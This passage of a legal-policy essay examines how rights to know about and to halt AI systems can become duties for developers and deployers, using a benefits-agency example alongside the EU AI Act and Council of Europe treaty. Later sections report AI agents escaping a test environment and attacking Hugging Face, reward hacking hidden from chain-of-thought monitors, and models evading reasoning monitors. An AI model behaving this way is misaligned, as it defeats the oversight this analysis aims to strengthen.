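# Rights to know what AI systems do and to halt them: turning them into duties for developers and operators

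## What the two rights are and what a law must specify

People affected by an artificial intelligence (AI) system make two claims on the organisations behind it. The first is to know whether the system took part in a decision about them, what it did, and on what grounds. The second is to have the power to stop the system when it does harm. Campaigners and some lawyers call both claims rights. Such a right does little until a law specifies who must act on it, by when, and what happens if they don't.

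Suppose a national benefits agency uses software to handle claims for income and housing support. The software reads each claim, looks up the claimant's records, writes to employers and landlords, and can suspend a payment when it finds a mismatch. The agency bought it from a vendor, which built it on a language model trained by another company and runs it on a cloud host's servers. The software suspends a woman's housing support because her employer reported the same wages twice. She wants to know whether a machine did this and what information it used. She also wants someone to stop it, in her own case and perhaps in other people's, since the software handles 200 claims an hour and a fault that goes unnoticed for an eight-hour day can affect 1,600 claims.

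Much of the vocabulary for these parties comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI. The language model is an *AI model*, a trained program that produces outputs and is separate from the product built around it. The claims software is an *AI system*, a working product or service that runs on one or more models. It is also an *AI agent*, because it carries out tasks in several steps, under little supervision, using tools such as databases, browsers or payment services. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their direct access to such tools, which lets them take actions that a chatbot would only describe. The vendor is the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The agency is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The woman is an *affected person*, and would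 be one even if she had never used the software. The claims agent counts as a *high-risk system* because the AI Act lists public benefits, along with hiring and credit, among the uses subject to strict duties.

### Where the two claims stand in law

No treaty sets out either claim as a general human right, but parts of both follow from older rights. European privacy law lets a person ask how an automated decision used her personal data. Rules on fair procedure, known as due process, normally require an authority that cuts off a benefit to give reasons and hear objections. The right to an effective remedy, in Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, requires states to redress violations of other rights.

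The claim to stop a system rests mostly on that right to a remedy. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on its AI treaty, describes an effective remedy as one "capable of directly remedying the impugned situations". If the claims agent suspends the woman's housing support again every month, repaying the missed support does not meet that description, but taking her case away from the agent does. On this argument, she can have the agent halted in her own case, but it is much less clear that she can have it halted for the whole agency. The argument also requires a violation, so it offers little to someone who only fears what the agent will do next month.

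The treaty itself is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 14, states must make accessible and effective remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI systems. To support this, they must see to it that:

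- organisations document systems that could significantly affect human rights, and pass the relevant information to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to affected persons;
- the information is good enough for those persons to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself;
- the persons concerned can complain to a competent authority.

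Article 15 requires states to keep procedural safeguards available wherever an AI system significantly impacts the enjoyment of human rights, and to "seek to ensure" that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human. The power to contest the *use* of a system is the closest the treaty comes to letting an individual stop one. Article 16 adds a collective form of this power by requiring states to assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though each state decides for itself which uses those are.

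The scope of these rules depends heavily on their qualifying words. The Council of Europe commentary leaves each state to decide what counts as a significant effect and what "substantially informed" means. A benefits agency whose caseworkers click to confirm every suspension could argue that the caseworker made the decision and the AI agent only advised. If the state accepted that argument, the rule on contesting decisions would not cover most of the agency's work.

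The negotiators had started with a stronger provision. In March 2021 a working group drafted a text under which every individual "has the right to be informed" that they are interacting with an AI system. The Council of Europe's *Outcome from Sub-Working Group 2* (2021) includes the delegates' marginal notes on it. Canada asked whether this right derived from an existing one or was a new one for AI alone. An alternative draft replaced the individual's right with a duty on deployers to inform people "whenever confusion may arise", and Canada replied that nobody had settled who would judge when it does. Estonia asked whether users had a right, deployers had an obligation, or both, and whether both were needed. ALLAI, a civil society participant, instead proposed new rights where existing ones leave gaps, such as a right to an explanation from systems that process no personal data and so fall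 outside data protection law. The group's minutes nonetheless include a call for caution about "new rights".

The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) still gave any person "the right to know" and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead of the machine. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December dropped the human option from that provision and replaced the right with a duty on states to ensure notification. The words "seek to" were still in dispute in that draft, and the final text kept them. Estonia's question was fair, since a duty with a named bearer may serve the benefits claimant better than a right that nobody in particular has to honour. But the final wording gives her neither a right nor a duty on the deployer, and requires only that the state seek to ensure notification.

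The treaty also does not bind anyone yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, which the Council of Europe (2026) received from the EU on 15 May. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing. Signatories must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this condition "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form and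 for now mainly a signal.

### The political demand and the objection to new rights

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March outside the negotiations, puts the demand more bluntly. Its signatories are 313 organisations and 908 people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman. They want powerful AI systems to have mechanisms that let human operators shut them down promptly, and they want no system built to resist shutdown. On the right to know, they ask for clear labels on AI-generated content, honest accounts of what systems can do, and "failure transparency", meaning that if a system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible.

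The statement is politically striking because of who signed it, but it leaves out most of what a law would have to specify. It gives the off-switch to operators, so the woman in the benefits case could not use it. It calls for it to be possible to find out why a system failed, but doesn't specify who should be able to find out or how soon. The organisers also published a poll of 1,004 likely US voters, in which 80% chose humans in charge with strong oversight, 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI, and 10% were unsure. With the options worded that way, the result reflects a general mood but is a poor guide to support for any particular duty once someone has to pay for it.

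Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, reports that many human rights lawyers dislike new rights because they fear "rights inflation", the worry that a longer list makes each right count for less. Announcing a new right also implies that existing rights never covered the issue, and a government accused of violating them could use that in its defence. It is also unclear whether human rights bind the vendor, the model company and the host, because the law developed to restrain states and these are private firms. Shany adds that enforcement usually depends on an individual victim coming forward, while the harms of AI systems are often dispersed and hard for any one victim to see.

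Shany still favours an international AI bill of rights because existing documents are either too abstract or too technical to guide anyone's conduct. It would have seven principles, which states would develop as non-binding standards at first. Another reply to the objection requires no new right. States have long had a duty to protect people from abuses by private parties, as well as to refrain from abuses themselves. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, start from that duty, add a responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and call for access to remedy. On this view, a state that passes a law requiring a vendor to keep records or build a stop control is fulfilling a duty it already had. The claimant has the same rights to privacy, fair procedure and a remedy as before, but now has someone to hold responsible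 for respecting them. Canada made a similar suggestion in the Council of Europe working group in 2021, when it said that legislation or regulation might achieve the same ends without new rights.

The reply seems right only to the extent that states legislate, because the Guiding Principles themselves do not bind companies. Shany calls the framework for business and human rights arguably "under-effective", and finds that some major AI companies have very general human rights policies and tend to lack independent complaints procedures. The objection also doesn't apply to the agency in the benefits case, because the agency is part of the state and human rights law binds it directly.

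### From a vague right to a full duty

If the work falls to ordinary legislation, the law must specify seven things to make a duty enforceable: who holds the claim (the holder), who must act (the duty-bearer), what event or evidence makes the duty apply (the trigger), what the duty-bearer must do or hand over (the content), how quickly (the time limit), how anyone can later show that it did so (the proof), and what follows if it did not (the remedy). The trigger might be a decision, a request, or a *serious incident*, an event grave enough that a law requires a report to an authority. If the drafters leave out an element, the duty-bearer tends to decide it, usually in a way that suits its own interests.

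Suppose a legislature begins with "People have the right to know when AI affects them." The table shows one way to complete that statement for the benefits agency. The completed version relies on a *log*, the stored, time-stamped record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions.

| Element | In the vague right | In a duty on the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | "People" | Any claimant whose payment stops, shrinks or fails to start |
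| Duty-bearer | Nobody | The agency, even if the vendor's software sends the letter |
| Trigger | "Affects" | The agent suspends, cuts or refuses a payment, or a caseworker does so on its recommendation |
| Content | "Know" | A letter stating that an AI agent took part, which facts it used, where they came from, and how to object |
| Time limit | None | Within 24 hours, and in any case before the next payment date |
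| Proof | None | The log entry for the decision and a dated copy of the letter |
| Remedy | None | If the agency cannot produce both, it resumes the payment until it has sent a proper letter |

The trigger is worded so that a confirming click does not exempt a decision from the law. The remedy spares the claimant from having to prove that the agent made a mistake, which she could hardly do from outside, and makes the agency prove that it told her. This means the agency will sometimes go on paying people who are not entitled to the money, and a legislature might want to let it recover those sums later or make an exception for suspected organised fraud. The 24-hour figure is also open to argument, but any figure should follow from the harm. Here, rent falls due on a fixed day, and an agent that runs day and night can decide 4,800 claims in 24 hours.

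### What a stop requires in addition

The same seven elements apply to a duty to stop a system, but this duty is harder to specify than a duty to inform. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that a "kill switch" is an institution, not a device as people usually describe it, and asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a system. What can be halted, at what point, how fast, and with what collateral harm? Who may halt it, under what conditions, and over whose objection? What evidence is enough to justify halting it? Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming, or disputing the halt?

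Perez's first two questions distinguish *stop capacity*, the technical means to halt a system, from *stop authority*, the legal or contractual power to have it halted. The word "switch" blurs this distinction. In the benefits case, the vendor may be able to revoke the agent's access to the payments database within seconds but have no authority to interrupt a public service, while the agency's night manager has that authority but no technical means to halt the agent. The agency might set a numerical threshold for the evidence needed to justify a halt, such as ten wrongful suspensions in an hour.

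The seven-part list does not naturally cover who gets to establish that the suspensions were wrongful. The claimants will probably notice first, but forty angry phone calls to the call centre will not count as evidence if the rules accept only what the vendor's engineers find in the logs.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None fully covers how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, and when operation may resume. This gap matters in practice because Perez's separate study of recorded AI incidents found that nobody stopped the system in about four out of five cases.

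A law also has to specify the *scope of a stop*, meaning whether it halts the system for one person, one deployer or everyone. A halt for one person sends the woman's file to a caseworker and takes about an hour of the agency's time. A halt for the deployer leaves the agency with 200 claims an hour and, very likely, too few staff to read them. If the model company withdraws the model for everyone, hospitals and banks that had no part in the fault also lose their systems. The effects differ so much that it would be odd to let the same people order all three kinds of stop on the same evidence.

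The scope of a halt depends on engineering as well as law. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from all users.

Halting a system can also leave harm in place. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to halt in a *safe state*, in which it does no further harm and its unfinished work is secure. If the operator cuts the claims agent's power, every payment it has suspended stays suspended. The woman still does not have her housing support, and no system is running that could reinstate it. A duty to stop the agent must therefore include a decision about the payments it has already acted on.

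### Dividing the duties, and how Article 25 can move them

Four organisations share control of the agent, and each can do things the others cannot. The model company can alter or withdraw the model and knows most about how it fails, but does not know who the claimants are. The vendor decides what the agent logs, which tools it can use and where the stop control is. The agency knows the claimants and has legal power over their payments, but cannot inspect the model. The host can shut down the servers at once, but cannot see the claims being processed on them.

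It makes sense to put each technical duty on whoever has the control and information to carry it out, and to make the agency answerable to the claimant for all of them, so that she can complain without first working out who built what. The AI Act partly follows this pattern. It divides most duties for high-risk systems between provider and deployer and sets separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, but it has no category for the host as such.

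Article 25 of the Act can shift the provider's duties to another company or public body. That organisation becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the vendor had sold the agent as a general office assistant, and the agency had set it up to suspend payments by itself. The agency would then be the provider and would owe the design duties, even though the vendor designed the product.

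In July 2026 the EU amended the rules for what an original provider must do once another party becomes the provider of its system. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system but must cooperate closely with the new one. It must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of sale might be enough to do that.

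There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A vendor cannot prepare for every use its customers think up, and an agency that lets an office assistant cut off people's rent money has made the dangerous choice itself. But the exemption leaves the duties with the agency, which cannot retrain the model, may never learn how it tends to fail, and may be unable to add a stop control that reaches all of it. The agency therefore owes the claimant duties that it cannot perform.

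Another paragraph of the same article helps somewhat by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to set out in a written agreement the information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to comply. The exemption does not mention that paragraph, so the requirement appears to apply even when the exemption does. But it is unclear how an agency would get an unwilling vendor to agree to useful terms after the purchase, which is a strong reason to settle them beforehand.

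### Which EU duties apply now

The question is still theoretical for most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices and toys, apply from 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include the requirement that people be able to halt a system safely and the deployer's duty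 to suspend a system it has reason to think dangerous.

Other parts are in force. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the prohibitions have applied since February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and the transparency duties of Article 50 and the enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office since August 2026. AKOS lists two further rules that apply from 2 December 2026: a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and a duty on providers of generative systems already on the market before August 2026 to mark their output as artificial. Article 50 helps the benefits claimant only a little. If the agent chats with her, she must be told that it is an AI system, but if it suspends her payment without communicating with her, the article does not require anyone to tell her that an AI system did it.

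The delay also affects the treaty. When the EU ratified the Framework Convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act, supported by other EU law, as the Dutch Treaty Database records. Much of what the Convention could require of a vendor in Europe therefore will not apply until December 2027.

A public agency may have even longer, since Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date was part of a transitional rule for systems already in use when the high-risk duties began. If it still applies only to those systems, an agency that bought its claims agent in 2026 has until 2030, but one that buys it in 2028 must comply from the first day.

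## Keeping records of what an AI system does

A duty to explain a decision, or to halt the system that made it, depends on someone being able to find out later what the system did. The benefits agency cannot write an honest letter to the woman whose housing support it suspended unless it can look up which facts the agent used. If it later halts the agent, it needs a list of the payments the agent changed to know which ones to restore.

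A log made at the time is often the only good evidence of what an AI agent did. Investigators could often reproduce what older software did by running it again on the same data, but this works badly for agents. A language model can give different answers to the same input, the vendor may have changed the model's instructions since the first run, and the wage register that the agent consulted in March will hold different entries in May.

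### What a usable log contains

In May 2026 a scientific meeting in Singapore produced a research agenda, the *Singapore Consensus*, with a companion report on agents. In that report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) propose that authorised people should be able to reconstruct an agent's whole chain of decisions and actions. They ask developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and the agent's written reasoning, including the plans it rejected. For a public agency, it makes sense to also log who gave the instruction, which version of the model ran, what the agent had permission to do, and which human approved the result. The table shows how these entries might look for the woman's suspended payment.

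| What the log holds | Entry for the suspended payment | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nightly income check, set up by the payments team | Agency |
| Version | The model's version number and the vendor's instructions to it that night | Model company and vendor |
| Inputs | The claim, and two identical wage reports from one employer | Vendor |
| Tool calls | A search of the wage register, then a command to suspend the payment | Vendor |
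| Permissions | May suspend housing support without asking a caseworker | Agency and vendor |
| Output | "Income above limit, suspend" | Vendor |
| Effect | Payment status changed at 02:14, rent unpaid on the 1st | Agency |
| Human approval | None beforehand; a caseworker confirmed at 09:05, after four seconds | Agency |

The inputs matter most to the woman. A log of only the output would make the suspension look correct, because two wage payments would have put her above the limit. The output and the effect need separate entries because a command can fail or run twice. The four seconds in the last row help show whether the caseworker made a decision at all. Without that record, the agency might claim that the caseworker did.

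If an agent hands part of its work to other agents, the record of that work can become fragmented at each handover. Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for keeping the record coherent to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents, in this case the vendor.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the article also lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use. It has no such list for systems used in decisions about benefits, hiring or credit.

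The three purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected. A vendor could log error messages, response times and version changes, argue that these are enough, and leave out the two wage reports. Bengio and colleagues see regulators converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions, but Article 12 clearly requires only that they be automatic. Technical standards could supply the other requirements, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed these duties.

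The Act requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) to keep the logs under their control. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Who holds which logs therefore depends on how the vendor delivers the product. If the vendor runs the agent as an online service, the vendor has most of the logs, and the agency has its payment records and whatever the vendor lets it download. If the agency runs the software in its own account with the cloud host, the agency may have nearly everything. Neither article applies to the model company or the host if they only supply the vendor. The vendor can obtain their part of the records through the written agreement with suppliers that Article 25 requires, for instance by asking for notice of every change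 to the model.

A six-month minimum is short for a dispute over benefits. A claimant who discovers in November that the agent has underpaid her since February may find that the agency has already deleted some of the entries she needs. She could argue that an "appropriate" period for a benefits system must be longer, but the agency decides that first, and the evidence would be gone by the time she objected. A legislature could avoid this by tying the minimum to the time limit for appeals.

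Many agents will never come under these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems. For example, nobody has to keep an Article 12 log for an agent that answers a company's email, though such an agent can do a fair amount of damage to outsiders. Chinese guidance on logging is broader. Bengio and colleagues cite a national framework under which operators of large-model services should log system and user activity, and official security advice that calls for complete log auditing of open-source agents.

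### Storage, search, integrity and privacy

Storage is the easy part. Running around the clock at 200 claims an hour, the claims agent handles 878,400 claims in 183 days, roughly the six-month minimum. If it takes 40 logged steps per claim, at 2 kilobytes a step, the log comes to

200 × 24 × 183 × 40 × 2 KB ≈ 70 GB,

which fits on a memory stick. Two kilobytes is enough for a command and its result but not for a scanned tenancy agreement. If the agency stored the full text of everything the agent read, at perhaps 100 kilobytes a step, it would need about 3.5 terabytes, which a single hard drive can hold.

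Searching the log is harder, because it has about 35 million entries. Staff can easily find the woman's forty entries if each carries her claim number. Finding everyone else who lost money because an employer reported the same wages twice takes more work, because nobody labelled that fault when it happened. If the log stores employer, month and amount in separate fields, an analyst can look for duplicates in minutes. If it stores them as free text, the agency has to write a program to extract them, or use another AI model and check its output. The vendor's choice of fields therefore partly determines which faults the agency can trace later. A shared case number and synchronised clocks also save staff from matching the vendor's entries to the agency's by hand.

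Integrity is a problem because the organisation that keeps the log may have the most to lose from it. A common safeguard is tamper-evident storage, in which the software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1).

If somebody edits entry 500, its hash will no longer match, and anyone who recomputes the chain will detect the change. An insider with full control could hide the change by recomputing every later hash, so the agency should send the latest hash to an outside auditor each day. At 32 bytes a day, the hashes would total less than 6 kilobytes over the six months. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework, AGENTSAFE, that would tie every action of an agent to a cryptographic chain of evidence.

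Such a chain cannot reveal an action that was never logged, or an entry that was false when written. It helps if the component that carries out tool calls writes the log without the model's involvement. The agency can also compare records from different sources. If its payments database shows 212 suspensions on a given day and the vendor's log contains 209 commands to suspend, somebody has to account for the three extra suspensions.

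The more complete a log is, the greater the privacy risk. A complete log for the claims agent would include the income, rent and family circumstances of everyone who made a claim. Google's security guidance for agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, treats logs as targets for attackers that need their own protection. One option is to divide access into tiers. The claimant would see the entries on her own case, and the vendor's engineers would see entries with codes in place of names. An auditor or regulator could open the full log, and the system would record each time they did. Perez wants regulators and outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to see the evidence that would justify a stop. OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of an agent's actions. In the benefits case the user is the agency, so the ledger would help the claimant only if the law extended it to affected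 persons.

Deletion rules have to protect claimants from exposure without destroying evidence they may need. The agency could delete the full inputs after six months, keep a short record of each decision and the facts behind it until the time for appeal runs out, and suspend deletion of both as soon as anyone complains. EU data protection law leaves room for this, because the right to have data erased does not apply where an organisation needs the data for a legal claim or must keep it by law.

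Deleting an entry would normally break the chain of hashes. To avoid this, the agency can encrypt each claimant's entries with a separate key and compute the hashes from the encrypted text. When the agency destroys a claimant's key, her entries become unreadable, but the chain can still be verified.

### Identifying the agent behind an action

A log is of little use to someone who does not know whose agent acted. An employer who gets an odd letter from the claims agent can see the agency's name on it, but a website that receives thousands of automated requests may have only the network addresses they came from.

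Alan Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Others could use it to look up the system's safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. They compared this to identifying a particular aircraft as well as its type. Related work by Chan and colleagues on making agents more visible combined identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) broadened the idea to shared systems outside the agents, which would attribute actions to an agent or the person behind it, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

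Companies had built parts of this into their products by July 2026, when Bengio and colleagues published their survey. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every web request it sends so the receiving site can verify its origin, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare supports similar checks. Google Cloud ties each agent's identity to the environment it runs in, which stops anyone from using stolen credentials elsewhere. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, supports credentials that show whom an agent is acting for. Alibaba Cloud offers identity management for agents.

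These features do not form a common system. A signature can prove that a request came from a ChatGPT agent, but it doesn't lead the recipient to the log entry that explains the request. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and certification, and a Chinese standards committee has begun work on identity codes. The United States started an agent standards initiative in 2026. So far these are guidance and standards projects, and none creates a general legal duty for companies to identify their agents.

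Some software also creates and destroys agents so quickly that lasting credentials are impractical. An identifier that openly named the user would let every website track that person. A system like vehicle number plates seems preferable, in which anyone can read the identifier but only the operator can link it to a user, and must do so when an authority makes a lawful request.

When an AI agent's actions can't be traced to its operator, the victim of an attack may not know who is responsible, as happened in July 2026. During an internal OpenAI test of its models' cyber capabilities, with reduced safeguards, agents escaped the test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Perez, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down without learning who was behind it. Four more days passed before OpenAI established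 that the agents were its own.

Hugging Face could halt the activity on its own machines, but it could not ask the operator to halt the agents or preserve the evidence until it knew where the activity came from.

Identifying the responsible company did not establish what had happened. The first public account described a single system that strayed in pursuit of its test objective. Perez notes that two reports on 26 August superseded it, one by OpenAI and one by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Probably no one could have corrected the first account without stored records of what the agents did.

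Signed requests would probably not have closed the four-day gap, because an agent that has escaped its operator's controls need not send its requests through the route where the operator adds signatures. An operator would have a better chance of finding the source within hours if it kept connection records for its test machines and had a contact point where victims could send their own records for comparison. The AI Act's logging duties did not apply, because they cover high-risk systems and the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. Even if they had applied, they would not have required these measures.

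### Whether a model's own account can serve as the record

Many current models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer or act. Operators may be tempted to treat this text as the record of a decision, since it already exists and a caseworker can read it. It can also help investigators. METR and Redwood examined both the agents' reasoning and their behaviour in the July incident, and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's automated scorer worked.

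The text may not match what the model did, though. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for adding numbers near 36 to numbers near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup.

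Reasoning that a model writes before answering can be just as incomplete. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, and the measure is strict. In July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. But a benefits claimant still needs to know about the hint itself. If a caseworker's note saying "probably working off the books" influenced the decision to suspend her benefits, she can't answer it unless someone tells her about it.

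Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google looked for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), hacking-related words became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from scoring, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

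An auditor who relied on the model's own admissions would have missed 112 of every 1,000 shortcuts at the start of that run and 364 at the end. The auditor would probably have reported an improvement, because the admissions were becoming rarer. One small run cannot show how often deployed models leave things out. But if training penalises what a model writes about a shortcut, the model may learn to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it, even if it has no intent to deceive.

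*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a statement from Google that it avoids training against its monitors to keep the reasoning useful. The benefits agency cannot check such a statement from the logs. The law should therefore require a provider that wants to offer written reasoning as evidence to document whether any part of the training rewarded or penalised that reasoning.

Deliberate concealment is a separate risk, and the evidence on it is mixed. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, from March 2026, describes tests in which researchers told models to keep certain things out of their reasoning, such as the word "chromosome" when answering a genetics question. Most models managed this less than 10% of the time. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at it, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not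 exist yet. TNW (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. According to thezvi's reading of Google's report, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat such monitoring too, though its performance on hard tasks suffers.

Seeing a model's written reasoning can make a reviewer miss more violations. Exame reports a simulated security test in which the UK AI Security Institute used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to review logs of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of logs or an explanation, and the institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers found cases where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions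 alone did not. It seems sensible to store the reasoning but have reviewers judge the actions first, and to use a reviewing model from a different company where possible.

In a dispute, the agency should have to use the inputs, the commands and the payments database to prove that its decision was right, regardless of what the agent wrote about them. The claimant should still be able to use the agent's written reasoning against the agency. If the agent wrote that the second wage report looked like a duplicate but suspended her payment anyway, that is strong evidence of a fault. The agency should have to produce both wage reports even if the agent wrote a clear explanation about income limits.

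## Telling people when and how an AI system affected them

A complete log helps the woman whose housing support stopped only if someone tells her what is in it. The law divides that task into separate duties, and an organisation may owe her one without owing her the others. She may have a right to know that a machine is answering her messages, and a separate right to be told in advance that an AI system will process her claim. After her support is suspended, she wants to know why. If her own AI assistant files papers for her, she also needs to know what it filed.

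In the EU, most of these duties come from the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

| What she learns | Rule | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| That she is dealing with AI | AI Act, Article 50 | A system interacts directly with her, unless that is obvious | The first interaction |
| That AI will process her case | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | An organisation obtains her data for fully automated decisions | On collection, or normally within a month if the data come from elsewhere |
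| That AI will process her case | AI Act, Article 26(11) | A high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about her | None stated |
| Why the decision came out as it did | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | She asks about a fully automated decision | One month, extendable to three |
| Why the decision came out as it did | AI Act, Article 86 | She asks about a decision based on a high-risk system's output | None stated |
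| What an agent did in her name | No specific rule | | |

### Dealing with a machine

Article 50 puts this duty on the provider, so the vendor must build the claims agent to identify itself. Under the European Commission's final guidelines, published in late July, any clear and accessible form of disclosure will do if it comes no later than the first exchange (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). The guidelines exclude customer service staff who use AI to help them, and AI responses that another person passes on. If a caseworker pastes the agent's paragraphs into a letter and signs it, Article 50 doesn't require anyone to mention the agent.

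People seem to want this disclosure. *The right to know* (Goodin, 2026) cites a UK survey in which 75% wanted to know when they were not dealing with a real person. It also cites a US study in which almost all adults used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% were aware of it. But in a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults, 48% said they wouldn't trust labels on AI content and 19% said they would.

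### Warning people beforehand

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to disclose that it makes automated decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the likely consequences. They clearly require this only for decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects.

Article 13 applies when the agency collects the data, which may be years before the suspension, and the warning is usually in a privacy notice that few people read. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as the wage register, and requires the agency to name the source. But it has an exception where legislation expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects the person's interests. An agency that draws on a statutory wage register would probably rely on that exception, so the woman might never learn that the agency used the register whose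 error cost her the rent money.

Article 26(11) of the AI Act is wider because it also covers systems that only assist with a decision, so it applies even if a caseworker confirms the result. But it requires the agency to tell her only that it uses such a system. The duty is in the postponed part of the Act and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the Act's transparency duties inform people but impose no substantive requirement of fairness, so an agency could give proper notice and still decide badly.

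### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the right to an explanation

The main authority on explanations after a decision is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to add to what it had already told her.

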